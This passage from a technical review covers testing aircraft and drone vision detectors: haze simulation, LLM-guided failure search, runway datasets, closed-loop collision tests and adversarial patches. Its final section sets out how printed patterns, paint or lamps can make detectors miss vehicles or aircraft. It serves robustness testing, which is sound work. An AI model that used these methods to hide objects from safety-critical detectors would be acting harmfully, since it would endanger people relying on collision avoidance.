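When visibility is 3 km, the camera receives 88% of a brightness difference from 100 m away, 40% from 700 m, 16% from 1,400 m and 2% from 3 km. A uniform layer that keeps 40% everywhere is therefore right for an intruder at 700 m but leaves far too much contrast for one at 1,400 m.

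Uniform haze added in software can make a test easier or harder than real haze would, depending on the scene. The test is harder if the intruder at 700 m is in front of the hillside. Real haze leaves 40% of the brightness difference between the aircraft's light and dark parts but only 2% of the differences between the hillside's trees and rocks, so the clutter almost disappears while the aircraft is still faintly visible. A uniform layer weakens both equally, so the aircraft remains hard to distinguish from the clutter.

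Adding haze in software also makes the noise too low. A real camera adds its noise after the light has passed through the haze, but a recorded image already contains noise, and the software weakens it along with everything else. The earlier pixel had a target difference of 400 electrons and noise of 100, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. If the background is the horizon sky, real haze that lets through 40% of the light reduces the difference to 160 and leaves the noise at 100, so the ratio falls to 1.6. Software that scales the recorded image by 0.4 also reduces the noise to 40, so the ratio stays at 4 and the target looks fainter but is no harder to separate from the noise.

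A better simulation gives every pixel a distance, from a terrain map and the known position of the intruder, and calculates:

hazy brightness = clear brightness × t + horizon sky brightness × (1 − t), where t = exp(−3.912 R / V)

It then adds fresh noise and rounds the result to the camera's brightness levels. The added noise is about 92 electrons in the example, because independent noises combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Even this version assumes haze is equally dense everywhere. A few real encounters in measured visibility are still needed to check whether the simulated losses are about right.

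### AutoODD: letting a language model look for failures

A tester who works from a list of conditions can find failures only under those conditions and their combinations. Testing every combination takes a long time, and choosing combinations at random wastes most of the tests on easy scenes. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a large language model to make the choice, because the model encodes some general knowledge of which conditions resemble each other.

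They applied it to AirTrack, the detector that Ghosh and colleagues built, with five categories:

| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Twilight, afternoon, sunset |
| Cloud | Clear, scattered, broken, overcast |
| Background | Low-rise city, high-rise city, small mountains, tall mountains, open fields, industrial area |
| Season | Summer, autumn, winter with snow, rainy |
| Weather | None, heavy rain, snow, fog, thunderstorm |

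The language model picks one option from each category. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can produce images, creates a matching scene from templates based on the TartanAviation dataset. A program then animates the scene with an aircraft track from the same dataset. AirTrack processes the animation and either passes or fails. The language model uses the pattern of outcomes so far to choose the next scene.

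Meanwhile, a second program turns each option into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar words. It fits a Gaussian process to the results for each category. This statistical method estimates the chance of failure at an untested point from the results at nearby points, with more uncertainty where no tested point is close. If four out of five tests in heavy rain have failed, it will also estimate a high chance of failure in a thunderstorm, but with less certainty.

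In a set fraction of steps, the program overrides the language model and takes the next scene from the Gaussian process. The paper describes that scene in one place as the most likely failure and in another as the most uncertain one. These are different strategies, because the first exploits a known weakness and the second explores scenes whose results are harder to predict.

The researchers first tried the method on a network that reads coloured handwritten digits, after removing all the 7s, all the cyan digits, or ten random pairs of digit and colour from its training data. The search worked much better when the gaps followed a pattern than when they were random. With AirTrack, overrides based on the Gaussian process uncovered failures faster than random overrides did. When the language model could consult the Gaussian process at any time but was not overridden, it did worse than with either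 kind of override, partly because it could repeat scenes it had already tried.

Judging by the language model's published log, AirTrack seems to perform poorly in heavy rain and fog and better in some clearer scenes. It also failed in the next scene the language model chose, an industrial area at twilight in summer with an overcast sky and heavy rain.

All these scenes are generated images, so AirTrack's results on them may not hold for real footage. AirTrack may fail because GPT-4o's rain looks unlike real rain, or pass because the generated rain happens not to hide the aircraft. The templates also come from ground cameras, whereas AirTrack was trained on images taken in flight. Martin and colleagues do not report checking the failures against real footage.

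The categories omit the intruder's distance and contrast, and "fog" could mean 200 m of visibility or 2 km. Some combinations hardly occur in nature, such as the 216 of 1,440 that pair a clear sky with heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm. Because each Gaussian process covers one category, it may poorly represent a failure that appears only when two conditions coincide, such as fog and a city background. The method is an inexpensive way to decide which conditions to film next, but a real recording has to confirm each failure before it counts as a limit of the detector.

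### Networks that learn the wrong clue

A network can do well in training by using a clue that merely happens to accompany the target, which researchers call shortcut learning. If almost every training image shows a dark aircraft against smooth sky, the network can succeed by looking for a dark spot on a smooth background, but this rule fails over farmland. Tiny targets encourage shortcuts because they have few other features to learn. *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) argues that networks for such targets tend to memorise simple visual patterns from the training data, and that researchers have hardly studied the effect on this task. Its remedy limits how strongly training can adjust the early layers, where the network picks up these patterns.

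A tester can expose a shortcut by changing one property of an image and keeping the rest. For example, a program can copy an aircraft from the sky onto farmland at the same size and adjust its brightness to keep the same contrast with the background. If the detector now misses the aircraft, the background was influencing its decision. The reverse test erases the aircraft and fills the gap with sky. If the detector still reports an aircraft, it must be responding to something else in the image.

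Developers can also train the network on transformed images, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the right answer. Martin and Scherer worked on targeted image transformation of this kind for long-range aircraft detection in 2024, and the AutoODD paper cites their work when warning of failures that emerge only under particular combinations of conditions. But pasted aircraft often have slightly unnatural edges, and a network trained on many of them may learn to find the edges, which would be another shortcut.

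A detector's confidence scores may not show that it is failing. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program at first performed well under perfect conditions, using data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. On data from a new angle, it was right only about 25% of the time, yet its confidence in its answers was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

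Later accounts have made the details less clear. The 90% was the program's confidence, so the case does not show accuracy falling from 90% to 25%. Military Times places the 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test. The numbers come from a general's remarks, not a test report, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. An aircraft would face a comparable change of angle if its detector had learned only from head-on views and then saw an intruder from above.

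### Runways: simulated images, unfamiliar airports and night

Runway detection allows more controlled tests of place and light, because runways don't move and a simulator can show each one from any position. For *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) generated 14,433 training images of 32 runways with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite pictures. They calculated each runway's position in the image from the coordinates of its four corners, so measuring a runway once is enough to label hundreds of images.

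The test set separates the effect of unfamiliar places from the effect of switching from generated to real images. It has 2,221 generated images of 79 runways at 40 airports absent from the training data. It also has 103 real frames from landing videos, some of which show runways that appear in the generated training images. If a detector finds one of these runways in the generated images but misses it in the real frames, the failure comes from the change in image type rather than from an unfamiliar place.

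All the generated images show clear daylight, so the dataset cannot be used to test vision systems in low visibility. This limitation matters less for some uses, since Ducoffe and colleagues report that most accidents to non-commercial airplanes happen during landing in good weather.

LARD 2.0 covers more places and image sources, with about 110,000 images of major airports from three satellite-based sources (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). Half of the airports appear only in the test set. On those airports, the detector trained within the domain reached the mAP of 0.97 given above at the usual required overlap of 0.5, but only 0.81 at a required overlap of 0.75. In good weather, a new airport therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the detector has to find the runway roughly, but placing the runway's edges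 precisely enough to steer by is harder.

Changing the image source reduced performance more. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four sources. Training on Google Earth images transferred best, probably because they combine satellite photographs with three-dimensional buildings and terrain. Training on all five sources gave the best average. But all the test images are generated, so the results measure transfer between renderings and don't show how well any of these detectors would do on a real approach.

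Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, tested on real images. They had 1,000 real daytime training images from 19 US airports and generated 10,000 more with X-Plane, half by day and half by night, from 199 airports. The test used 200 real images by day and 200 by night, all from eight airports absent from training. These are the average precision scores, averaged over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95:

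| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 0.586 | 0.152 |
| Simulated, day and night | 0.576 | 0.432 |
| Real and simulated mixed | 0.668 | 0.434 |
| Mixed, with training to make real and simulated runways look alike to the network | 0.675 | 0.438 |

At night, lamps outline the same runway shape that is visible by day, but the surface is dark and its colours and texture can't be seen. The detector trained on real daytime images had apparently relied on colour and texture. Other detectors did nearly three times as well on the same night images, so the images contained useful information that this detector missed.

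X-Plane worked far better in this test than in LARD 2.0. By day, training on simulated images alone worked as well as training on real ones, perhaps because the network had already been trained on many ordinary photographs. Poor transfer from X-Plane to satellite-based renderings apparently does not imply poor transfer to real photographs.

The night result is encouraging, but some of the gain may come from having ten times as many images and airports, since Chigot and colleagues do not give night scores for detectors trained with simulated daytime images alone. The differences between the last three rows at night are too small to matter, because the 200 images include 25 from each of eight airports. With a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same airport, they carry only about as much information as 15 independent images.

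Even the best detector was much worse at night than by day. How well detectors work in fog is still largely an open question. X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator can simulate fog, but Bougacha and colleagues used only good weather to keep all five sources comparable, and Chigot and colleagues tested only darkness.

### How much the remedies gain

The measured gains vary widely. Each row of the table gives a detector's scores before and after one change, and only the two scores within a row are comparable.

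| Change | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation of training images, RoI Transformer | DOTA, average of 19 disturbances | 0.399 | 0.412 |
| Random rotation, RetinaNet | Same | 0.373 | 0.365 |
| Mosaic training images, RoI Transformer | Same | 0.399 | 0.391 |
| ConvNeXt-T backbone, RoI Transformer | Same | 0.399 | 0.478 |
| Simulated daytime images added to real ones | Real runways by day | 0.586 | 0.653 |
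| Simulated day and night images added to real ones | Real runways at night | 0.152 | 0.434 |

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. General alterations, such as rotating an image or joining four into a mosaic, did little against noise and fog in tests by He and colleagues, and sometimes made performance worse. Copies that contain the expected disturbance work better. In earlier experiments cited by He and colleagues, networks trained on a particular kind of distortion outperformed people on that distortion but gained little on others. So a developer who trains and tests with the same software fog will overestimate the network's robustness. The test should use a different fog model, or preferably real fog.

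Wider data produced the largest gain in the condition that the training set lacked. Simulation is the practical way to fill such a gap, because a simulator can show night at 199 airports while a survey aircraft visits one. Adding the real images still raised the daytime score from 0.576 to 0.668. IQT's *Synthesizing Robustness* found a similar pattern in earlier work on identifying aircraft in satellite images. The best of its seven experiments combined targeted augmentation of real images with simulated images adapted to look more like them.

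The other approach is to clean up the image before detection. Dehazing reverses the formula for haze:

restored brightness = horizon sky brightness + (hazy brightness − horizon sky brightness) / t

The program has to estimate t from the image. A classic method, the dark channel prior, assumes that in clear air nearly every small patch of an image contains something very dark in at least one colour, and attributes any extra brightness there to haze. The assumption fails for the sky, which is the background for most intruders in Amazon's dataset.

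Even a perfect estimate adds no information. For a target at 1,400 m in 3 km visibility, t is 0.16, so the program multiplies both the target's faint difference from the background and the noise by about six, and the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. In an 8-bit image, a step of one brightness level in smooth haze becomes a step of six levels, which can look like a small, faint aircraft. If the program takes a target at 700 m to be at 1,400 m, it amplifies everything there two and a half times too much. A neural network trained to remove haze can also add plausible detail from its training images or smooth away a real speck.

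Dehazing may still help a detector trained in clear air, because it restores contrast to the levels the detector has learned. He and colleagues note that restoration methods handle only one or a few kinds of degradation and do not carry over to others, but they did not test whether restoring images first improves detection. A developer can test this for a particular system by recording hazy flights with and without intruders, running the detector with and without dehazing, setting the thresholds so that both versions give the same number of false alarms per hour, and comparing recall. A detector trained on hazy images is the obvious alternative to include in the comparison, since it needs no extra processing in flight.

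## Testing whether the aircraft avoids the collision

A detection score gives every missed detection equal weight, but a miss matters only if it makes the aircraft manoeuvre too late. A closed-loop test measures this directly by using the detector's output to steer a real or simulated aircraft and counting near mid-air collisions instead of correct bounding boxes. In the largest such test of a complete camera system, the background affected the outcome far more than detection scores had suggested.

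### When a miss matters

Suppose a light aircraft and a drone approach head-on at a closing speed of 87 m/s, and the drone avoids collisions by climbing at 1,500 ft per minute (7.6 m/s). The drone needs four seconds to gain 100 ft, even if the climb starts instantly.

Recall averaged over all distances gives each miss the same weight, even though the effect of a miss depends on how far away the intruder is. At 2 km, impact is 23 seconds away. A detector that processes eight images a second has about 150 more chances before the drone must climb, so one miss doesn't matter. At 400 m, impact is 4.6 seconds away and the detector has only about five images left before the drone must climb. If it misses the intruder in all five, the drone climbs too late. At 200 m, a detection hardly helps, because the drone can climb only about 17 m before impact.

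### How a closed-loop test works

The flight paths come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly near each other. In their review of collision avoidance systems, Katz and colleagues describe models built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of such a model draws the starting positions and speeds, and another updates them step by step while preserving relationships found in the data, such as faster flight at higher altitude.

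At each step, the simulator renders what the ownship's camera would record. The detector searches the image, a tracker estimates the intruder's position and velocity, and the avoidance logic chooses a manoeuvre. The simulator then moves both aircraft and renders the next image. Recorded video cannot replace this loop because the ownship's manoeuvres change what the camera sees. A turn can move the intruder out of view, and a climb can put ground behind an intruder that had been against the sky.

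The tester runs the same encounters with and without avoidance to get the risk ratio. If near mid-air collisions are very rare, this takes an impractical number of runs. Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. For example, if the simulator produces one kind of encounter 100 times too often, each near mid-air collision in it counts as a hundredth of one. Adaptive stress testing uses trial-and-error learning to search for the most likely failures, but it does not measure how often they occur.

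Radar tracks contain no scenery, so the tester must add the backgrounds, light and haze. Existing simulations may cover these conditions poorly. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reuses earlier avoidance-logic simulations, which were not designed to cover an operational design domain.

Simple flight paths can also make a test too easy. Drawing on their work at Amazon's drone delivery division, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* that patrol helicopters and paramotors at low altitude turn more often than cruising aircraft. The two camera tests described next assume that intruders fly straight.

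### AVOIDDS: the same detectors scored both ways

In *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) scored two detectors on still images and then in simulated encounters. They used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to render 72,000 images of intruder aircraft, divided equally among six cloud conditions, four US regions and three aircraft types. They kept 7,200 for testing.

One YOLOv8 detector was trained on all the conditions, and another on 6,944 images taken around Palo Alto, California, between 8 am and 3 pm with little cloud. On the test images, the first had an mAP of 0.866 and the second 0.764.

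Each detector was then tested in 8,640 encounters, 30 for every combination of cloud, region, time of day and aircraft type. The aircraft approached each other roughly head-on, each at 60 to 70 m/s, and the avoidance logic commanded climbs and descents. Every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision without avoidance, so the collision rates in the table are also risk ratios.

| Condition | mAP, broad training | Collision rate, broad training | mAP, narrow training | Collision rate, narrow training |
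|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 14.3% | 0.764 | 16.5% |
| Clear air | 0.856 | 15.8% | 0.687 | 18.8% |
| High cirrus | 0.900 | 13.4% | 0.827 | 15.3% |
| Stratus | 0.783 | 14.2% | 0.684 | 17.4% |
| Palo Alto | 0.900 | 14.4% | 0.865 | 16.0% |
| Boston | 0.885 | 14.7% | 0.722 | 16.3% |
| Oshkosh | 0.813 | 14.0% | 0.772 | 15.7% |
| Cessna 172 | 0.750 | 15.7% | 0.643 | 17.9% |
| King Air C90 | 0.852 | 13.2% | 0.761 | 16.4% |
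| Boeing 737-800 | 0.983 | 14.1% | 0.891 | 15.2% |

Broad training improved both measures, and the overall difference in collision rate is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On recall alone, the narrowly trained detector would have looked better, with 0.928 against 0.907 for the broadly trained one, but its precision was only 0.884 against 0.997. One possible reason recall and collision rate ranked the detectors differently is that the image test and the simulator used different confidence thresholds.

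In clear air, both detectors had their highest collision rates and a lower mAP than under four of the five kinds of cloud. Smyers and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that pale cloud gives better contrast, or that an intruder blends into the terrain more when the air is clear. They did not test either explanation, but both fit the contrast formula. Testers should therefore not assume that clear weather is easier for a detector.

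In other conditions, lower image scores did not come with much higher collision rates. The broadly trained detector had its lowest mAP of any cloud condition in stratus, a low layer of cloud, but its collision rate there was average. The same detector had both its lowest regional mAP and its lowest regional collision rate around Oshkosh, Wisconsin. For the narrowly trained detector, moving from Palo Alto to Boston cut mAP from 0.865 to 0.722 but raised the collision rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

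The Boeing 737 was the easiest aircraft to detect. The broadly trained system issued avoidance commands in 28% of time steps in encounters with the Boeing, compared with 16% for the King Air, yet it collided with the Boeing slightly more often. With 2,880 encounters for each aircraft, that difference could be due to chance. Surprisingly, though, a rise in mAP from 0.852 to 0.983 brought no visible benefit. The narrowly trained detector, however, had its lowest collision rate with the Boeing.

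Distance probably explains part of the mismatch. In 63% of the 72,000 images, the intruder is within 500 m, which leaves less than four seconds at a closing speed of 130 m/s. The image score therefore depends largely on detections that come almost too late. A detector also has several chances to spot the intruder during an approach, so a modest fall in recall may not delay the first detection by much.

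Smyers and colleagues do not report a run with perfect detection, so some of the collisions may come from the avoidance logic or the camera's limited field of view. The simulator also makes the task easier than avoiding a silent intruder, because once the detector finds the aircraft, the system gets its position by interrogating it, as if the intruder carried a transponder. The broadly trained detector's mAP was 0.847 for intruders lower than the ownship and 0.884 for higher ones, but there are no separate collision rates for the two groups.

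### ViSafe's control rule

In ViSafe, the intruder's position also comes from the images. Kapoor and colleagues fitted the six-camera system to a drone, with an extended version of AirTrack as the detector. Separate Kalman filters smooth the direction and distance to the intruder, so that noisy distance estimates don't make the direction less accurate. A controller then changes the drone's speed and heading, but not its height.

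The controller uses a control barrier function, a formula that is negative when the situation is safe and positive when it is not:

h = c + D^n − d^n − k v

Here d is the distance to the intruder, D is the minimum allowed distance, and v is the rate at which d changes, which is negative when the aircraft are closing. Kapoor and colleagues set c to 0.01, n to 0.3 and k to 0.2. h is higher when the aircraft are closing fast, so the controller reacts long before d shrinks to D.

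The rule limits how h may change:

rate of change of h ≤ −0.2 h

While h is negative, it may rise towards zero, but more and more slowly, so it never crosses it. If h is positive, it must fall by at least 20% of its value each second. From the turns and speed changes that satisfy the rule, the controller picks the one closest to the planned flight.

Suppose D is 50 m and a six-rotor drone closes at 20 m/s. With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, h turns positive when the drone is about 735 m away. But ViSafe reliably tracks a drone of that size only within 287 m, where h is already 1.8, so the controller has to recover from an unsafe state by cutting the closing speed by about 2.4 m/s every second.

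### ViSafe's results above and below the horizon

Kapoor and colleagues built a digital copy of their test site and sent its rendered images to the drone's onboard computer. They simulated every combination of ten weather and lighting conditions, three encounter geometries, and intruders above or below the horizon, with 200 runs per combination and 12,000 in total. When the drone kept to its plan, every run violated the minimum separation.

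| Encounters | Runs | Violations with ViSafe | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, head-on | 4,000 | 2,213 | 0.55 |
| Simulated, overtaking | 4,000 | 1,759 | 0.44 |
| Simulated, crossing | 4,000 | 2,099 | 0.52 |
| Simulated, above the horizon | 6,000 | 605 | 0.10 |
| Simulated, below the horizon | 6,000 | 5,466 | 0.91 |
| Real flights, above the horizon | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Real flights, below the horizon | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

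ViSafe's overall risk ratio in simulation is 0.51, but its performance depended heavily on the background. It prevented nine in ten violations when the other aircraft was seen above the horizon, and fewer than one in ten when it was seen below. The average closest distance rose from 31 m to 51 m above the horizon, but only from 29 m to 30 m below it.

On recorded video, Ghosh and colleagues found that AirTrack's recall per image was 0.63 above the horizon and 0.38 below it. In ViSafe's simulation, violations were nine times as common below the horizon as above it. The results are not directly comparable because the targets and scenes differ. But the controller needs a lasting track, and occasional detections may never produce one. Kapoor and colleagues say the system fails to establish a consistent track when the background changes fast. They also suspect that the network learned shortcuts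 from its training data.

F3442 sets a limit of 0.30 for crewed intruders that do not broadcast. With ViSafe's two simulated ratios, an operator could meet that limit only if no more than about a quarter of encounters were below the horizon.

The comparison is rough, because the intruders were small drones and the distance that counted as a violation was much smaller than usual. Kapoor and colleagues do not state that distance, but in the crossing runs without avoidance the aircraft came within 49 m of each other on average, and all 4,000 runs counted as violations. Katz and colleagues note in their review that researchers have proposed smaller collision volumes for small drones. The ViSafe results do not show that the system would keep clear of a light aircraft.

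Kapoor and colleagues also report that detection and tracking failed more often in some weather. They do not break down violations by weather, so readers cannot tell whether haze or low light made the below-horizon result worse.

The table covers 12 flights in the same three geometries. According to its counts, ViSafe violated the separation in two of four head-on flights, one of four overtaking flights and one of four crossing flights, though some of the ratios printed beside the counts do not match them. ViSafe had no violations in five more head-on flights, including two against a winged drone at a closing speed of 40 m/s.

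Six flights per background are weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the violation rate runs from 0% to 46% above the horizon and from 22% to 96% below it. Even if the background made no difference, all four violations would fall in one group about 6% of the time. The flights agree with the simulation on which background is worse, but the 12,000 simulated runs are the main evidence for the gap.

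Average distances would have hidden the problem in the flights. The mean closest distance was almost the same below the horizon (60 m) as above it (59 m), but the distances varied about four times as much below it, and a few wide misses there offset the close ones.

Kapoor and colleagues consider the simulation a conservative estimate, because the real flights had fewer violations. There were too few flights to support that. If the true violation rate above the horizon were the simulated 10%, six flights would all avoid a violation about half the time. Flight tests are more useful for checking a simulator's assumptions than for measuring a collision rate. The developers of ACAS Xa, the successor to the TCAS system on airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters and, according to Katz and colleagues, used the data to validate their simulation tools and find faults in the design.

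### Why a guarantee on the controller does not cover a missed intruder

A control barrier function comes with a mathematical proof that the aircraft stays safe if it starts in a safe state, the controller knows the intruder's position and velocity, and the aircraft can always perform the required manoeuvre. The proof does not cover how the controller obtains the intruder's position and velocity.

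When the detector misses the intruder, the controller has no distance to put into the formula, so the rule imposes no limit and the drone follows its planned path into the conflict. The proof is still correct, but it does not cover this case. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires perception with no false negatives, which real cameras cannot provide.

The overall risk ratio combines two kinds of failure:

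risk ratio = m + (1 − m) f

Here m is the share of intruders that the system fails to track in time, and f is the share of tracked intruders that it still fails to avoid. Even a perfect controller, with f at zero, cannot bring the risk ratio below m. For intruders above the horizon in ViSafe's simulation, f was at most about 0.10, even if the controller caused every violation. If the controller worked as well below the horizon, m must have been about 0.90 there, and a better controller could have prevented only a small part of those violations.

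Better avoidance logic can compensate for other camera errors. A camera measures direction well but distance badly, so errors in the intruder's estimated position lie mostly along the line of sight. Callari and colleagues show that, as a result, the intruder's predicted positions at closest approach spread roughly within one plane, which contains both aircraft's directions of flight. Their method steers the drone at right angles to that plane, towards the side away from the intruder, so it gains separation even if the distance estimate is wrong.

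In simulated encounters with crewed aircraft, this method worked substantially better than steering directly away from the intruder's predicted position. Both methods begin only after the system raises an alert, so neither helps with an intruder that the cameras have not detected.

### Training on the misses that cause collisions

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, use the effect of a miss on the final outcome to train the detector. They first estimate how often an ordinary detector misses intruders at each relative height and time before closest approach. A program then works backwards from closest approach. For each situation, it calculates the expected cost after a detection and after a miss, with a higher cost for a smaller final separation. The difference is the risk weight:

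risk weight = cost after a miss − cost after a detection

Suppose the weight is how much missing the intruder in one image raises the chance of a collision. When the intruder is far away, that chance might be 5% after a detection and 6% after a miss, because later images will probably reveal the intruder. The weight is then 0.01. Just before impact, the chance is close to 100% either way, so the weight is near zero. When there is just enough time to climb, the chance might be 10% after a detection and 60% after a miss, which gives a weight of 0.50.

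Corso and colleagues use these costs in two ways. They generate more training images of situations with high weights, and they add a term to the training penalty:

p × cost after a detection + (1 − p) × cost after a miss

Here p is the detector's confidence that an aircraft is present. Raising p reduces this term most where the risk weight is highest, so training most strongly encourages confident detections there.

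The program can also base the penalty on only the worst outcomes instead of the average. In a simpler test that used a camera to help balance a pendulum, moderate caution worked well but extreme caution worsened the results. The researchers think that if training always assumes the worst, failure looks inevitable everywhere and accuracy no longer seems to matter.

The aircraft test ran 1,000 simulated encounters using YOLOv5 detectors trained on 10,000 images from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. A near mid-air collision meant that two aircraft came within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically. Choosing the training images by risk reduced these near collisions by 33% compared with ordinary training. The extra penalty alone helped slightly, and combining the two methods gave a 37% reduction.

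Recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and precision from 0.78 to 0.79, both within the variation between training runs, so these scores alone would not have shown an improvement. The detector found about the same share of intruders, but more of its detections came when they could still prevent a collision.

The method has limits that matter for a real camera system. It assumes the system judges each moment separately, so it does not suit a tracker that builds up evidence over time. It treats false alarms as affecting only efficiency, although an unnecessary manoeuvre could bring the drone closer to another aircraft. As in AVOIDDS, the position of a detected intruder comes from interrogation.

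The risk weights also do not depend on the background. Against farmland, the detector is less likely to find a missed intruder in later images, so an early miss should carry more risk than one against the sky. A developer could estimate separate miss rates for sky and ground and recalculate the weights, which Corso and colleagues did not try.

### Using collisions to set the detector's requirement

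Closed-loop simulation can also show, before anyone builds a detector, how well it must perform. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) replaces the detector with a simple model of its performance. In this model, the chance of detection falls linearly with distance between 200 m and 1,000 m and is zero outside that range. Two parameters set the line, and a third sets the camera's horizontal field of view. For example, a line that starts at 100% at 0 m and would reach zero at 2,000 m gives a 75% chance of detection at 500 m.

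They then looked for all the combinations that kept near mid-air collisions below 30% of encounters. Testing 3,528 combinations with 10,000 encounters each takes about 35 million simulations. Their faster method assumes that similar detectors have similar collision rates, so each result is also partial evidence about similar detectors. The method adjusts how much it relies on this assumption as results come in, and focuses on combinations that look safe or have rarely been tried. It found the acceptable combinations with fewer simulations than the methods they compared it with, and at least 95% of the combinations it accepted met the 30% limit.

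A developer could repeat the search with a separate curve of detection against distance for each background. The simulation must also reproduce how misses cluster. A detector that misses half the images of every intruder can have the same curve as one that never detects half of the intruders, so the developer needs recordings of whole encounters to tell which to simulate.

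## Testing against deliberate deception

Haze and clutter hide a target by accident, but a person can also arrange a scene to make a detector fail. Researchers have done this by placing printed sheets on car roofs and on the surface beneath model aircraft. Someone might try the same against a working aircraft. The experiments also show how much a detector depends on what surrounds its target.

### How an adversarial pattern differs from camouflage

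Ordinary camouflage deceives the eye by bringing an object's colour and brightness closer to the background or by breaking up its outline. An adversarial pattern is meant to deceive a neural network, so it can be gaudy. For example, a person still sees a car when the pattern is on a colourful sheet on its roof.

A program makes an adversarial pattern by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the pattern until the network's score for the target falls. This is usually the objectness score, the network's confidence that a box contains any object.

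Mei and colleagues distinguish physical attacks, which change the scene before the camera records it, from digital attacks, which change the image afterwards. A digital change can be too faint for people to notice, but a camera would not pick up a change that faint if it were printed. A digital attacker therefore needs access to the aircraft's computer, and with that access could probably alter the detector's output directly.

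Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack they have the network's structure and weights, while in a black-box attack they have neither, so they typically develop the pattern on a substitute network and hope it transfers. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that the white-box case is realistic when a manufacturer uses an open-source detector, or when an attacker can obtain the detector and reverse-engineer it. Anyone can buy a commercial drone, so a developer should not rely on secrecy.

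### Who could attack which task

Objects on the ground are the easiest to disguise. A vehicle's owner can put a sheet on its roof to hide it from a searching drone, without needing access to the drone.

Tampering is more dangerous at a landing site. A delivery drone looks for a clear patch of ground, so a pattern that hides an obstacle could make an obstructed yard look safe. A pattern that makes the detector report a person who isn't there would only turn the drone away. At an airport, false markings could shift the network's estimate of the runway's edges, but the attacker would have to get past the fence and leave paint where pilots and ground staff would see it.

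The pilot of a light aircraft has little reason to hide from a drone that would otherwise keep clear, but the operator of a hostile drone has reason to hide it and could use paint or lamps to match its brightness to the sky. A lamp could also dazzle the camera, which requires no knowledge of the network, or imitate an aircraft and trigger a needless manoeuvre.

### Patterns pasted into images

The cheapest test adds the pattern to existing images with software. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, did this with ten detectors and overhead pictures of parked aircraft. They counted only the aircraft each detector found in the clean images, so every detector's average precision without a patch was 1. The table gives the scores of seven detectors with patches made for each one and, for comparison, with a patch of random noise.

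| Detector | Random patch on the aircraft | Adversarial patch on the aircraft | Adversarial patch beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| SSD | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The paper's headline drop of 0.88 is for YOLOv2, an early detector, and the other detectors lost much less. Patches made for other detectors and placed on the aircraft hardly affected Swin Transformer, which scored 0.79 to 0.86, compared with 0.89 for random noise.

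Testing a detector against a single attack can be misleading, because a better attack may succeed where that one failed. YOLOv5n appeared to be the most robust of the ten detectors when patches were on the aircraft, but only two detectors did worse when patches were beside it. A patch beside the aircraft covered none of the target, yet it did more damage than a patch on the aircraft for seven of the ten detectors.

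*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a more recent digital test on a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from above. The detector's mAP on clean images was 0.56.

| Position of the pattern | Random pattern | Adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Strips on three sides of the car | 0.27 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
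| Strips on two sides | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.11 |

In Woo and Lee's tests, a random roof patch caused about 70% of the mAP loss that the adversarial one did. This suggests that the adversarial design was not the main cause of the drop, although Woo and Lee say it was. Random strips placed on three sides of the car, without covering it, halved the score. Some of that loss may come from false detections on the strips themselves, but the result suggests that ordinary clutter close to a target can matter a lot.

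Simulated rain, fog, snow and lighting changes lowered the detector's mAP on unpatched cars to 0.34. Adversarial patterns still worked under these conditions, lowering mAP further to between 0.06 and 0.14.

Patterns developed with simulated weather lowered the objectness score less than those developed without it, but they lowered mean average precision (mAP) more in all six comparisons. Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness scores that including simulated weather does not make a pattern more effective. Because the two measures can give opposite results, a test should report missed targets as well as confidence.

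### Printed patterns filmed from above

Du and colleagues printed their patterns and filmed them with three cars from heights at which a small drone might fly. They filmed from a balcony 40 m above a side street and from a drone 60 m above a car park. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the car's roof, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 m long, on the ground around the car. The researchers had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, and had developed the patterns on pictures of the same two places.

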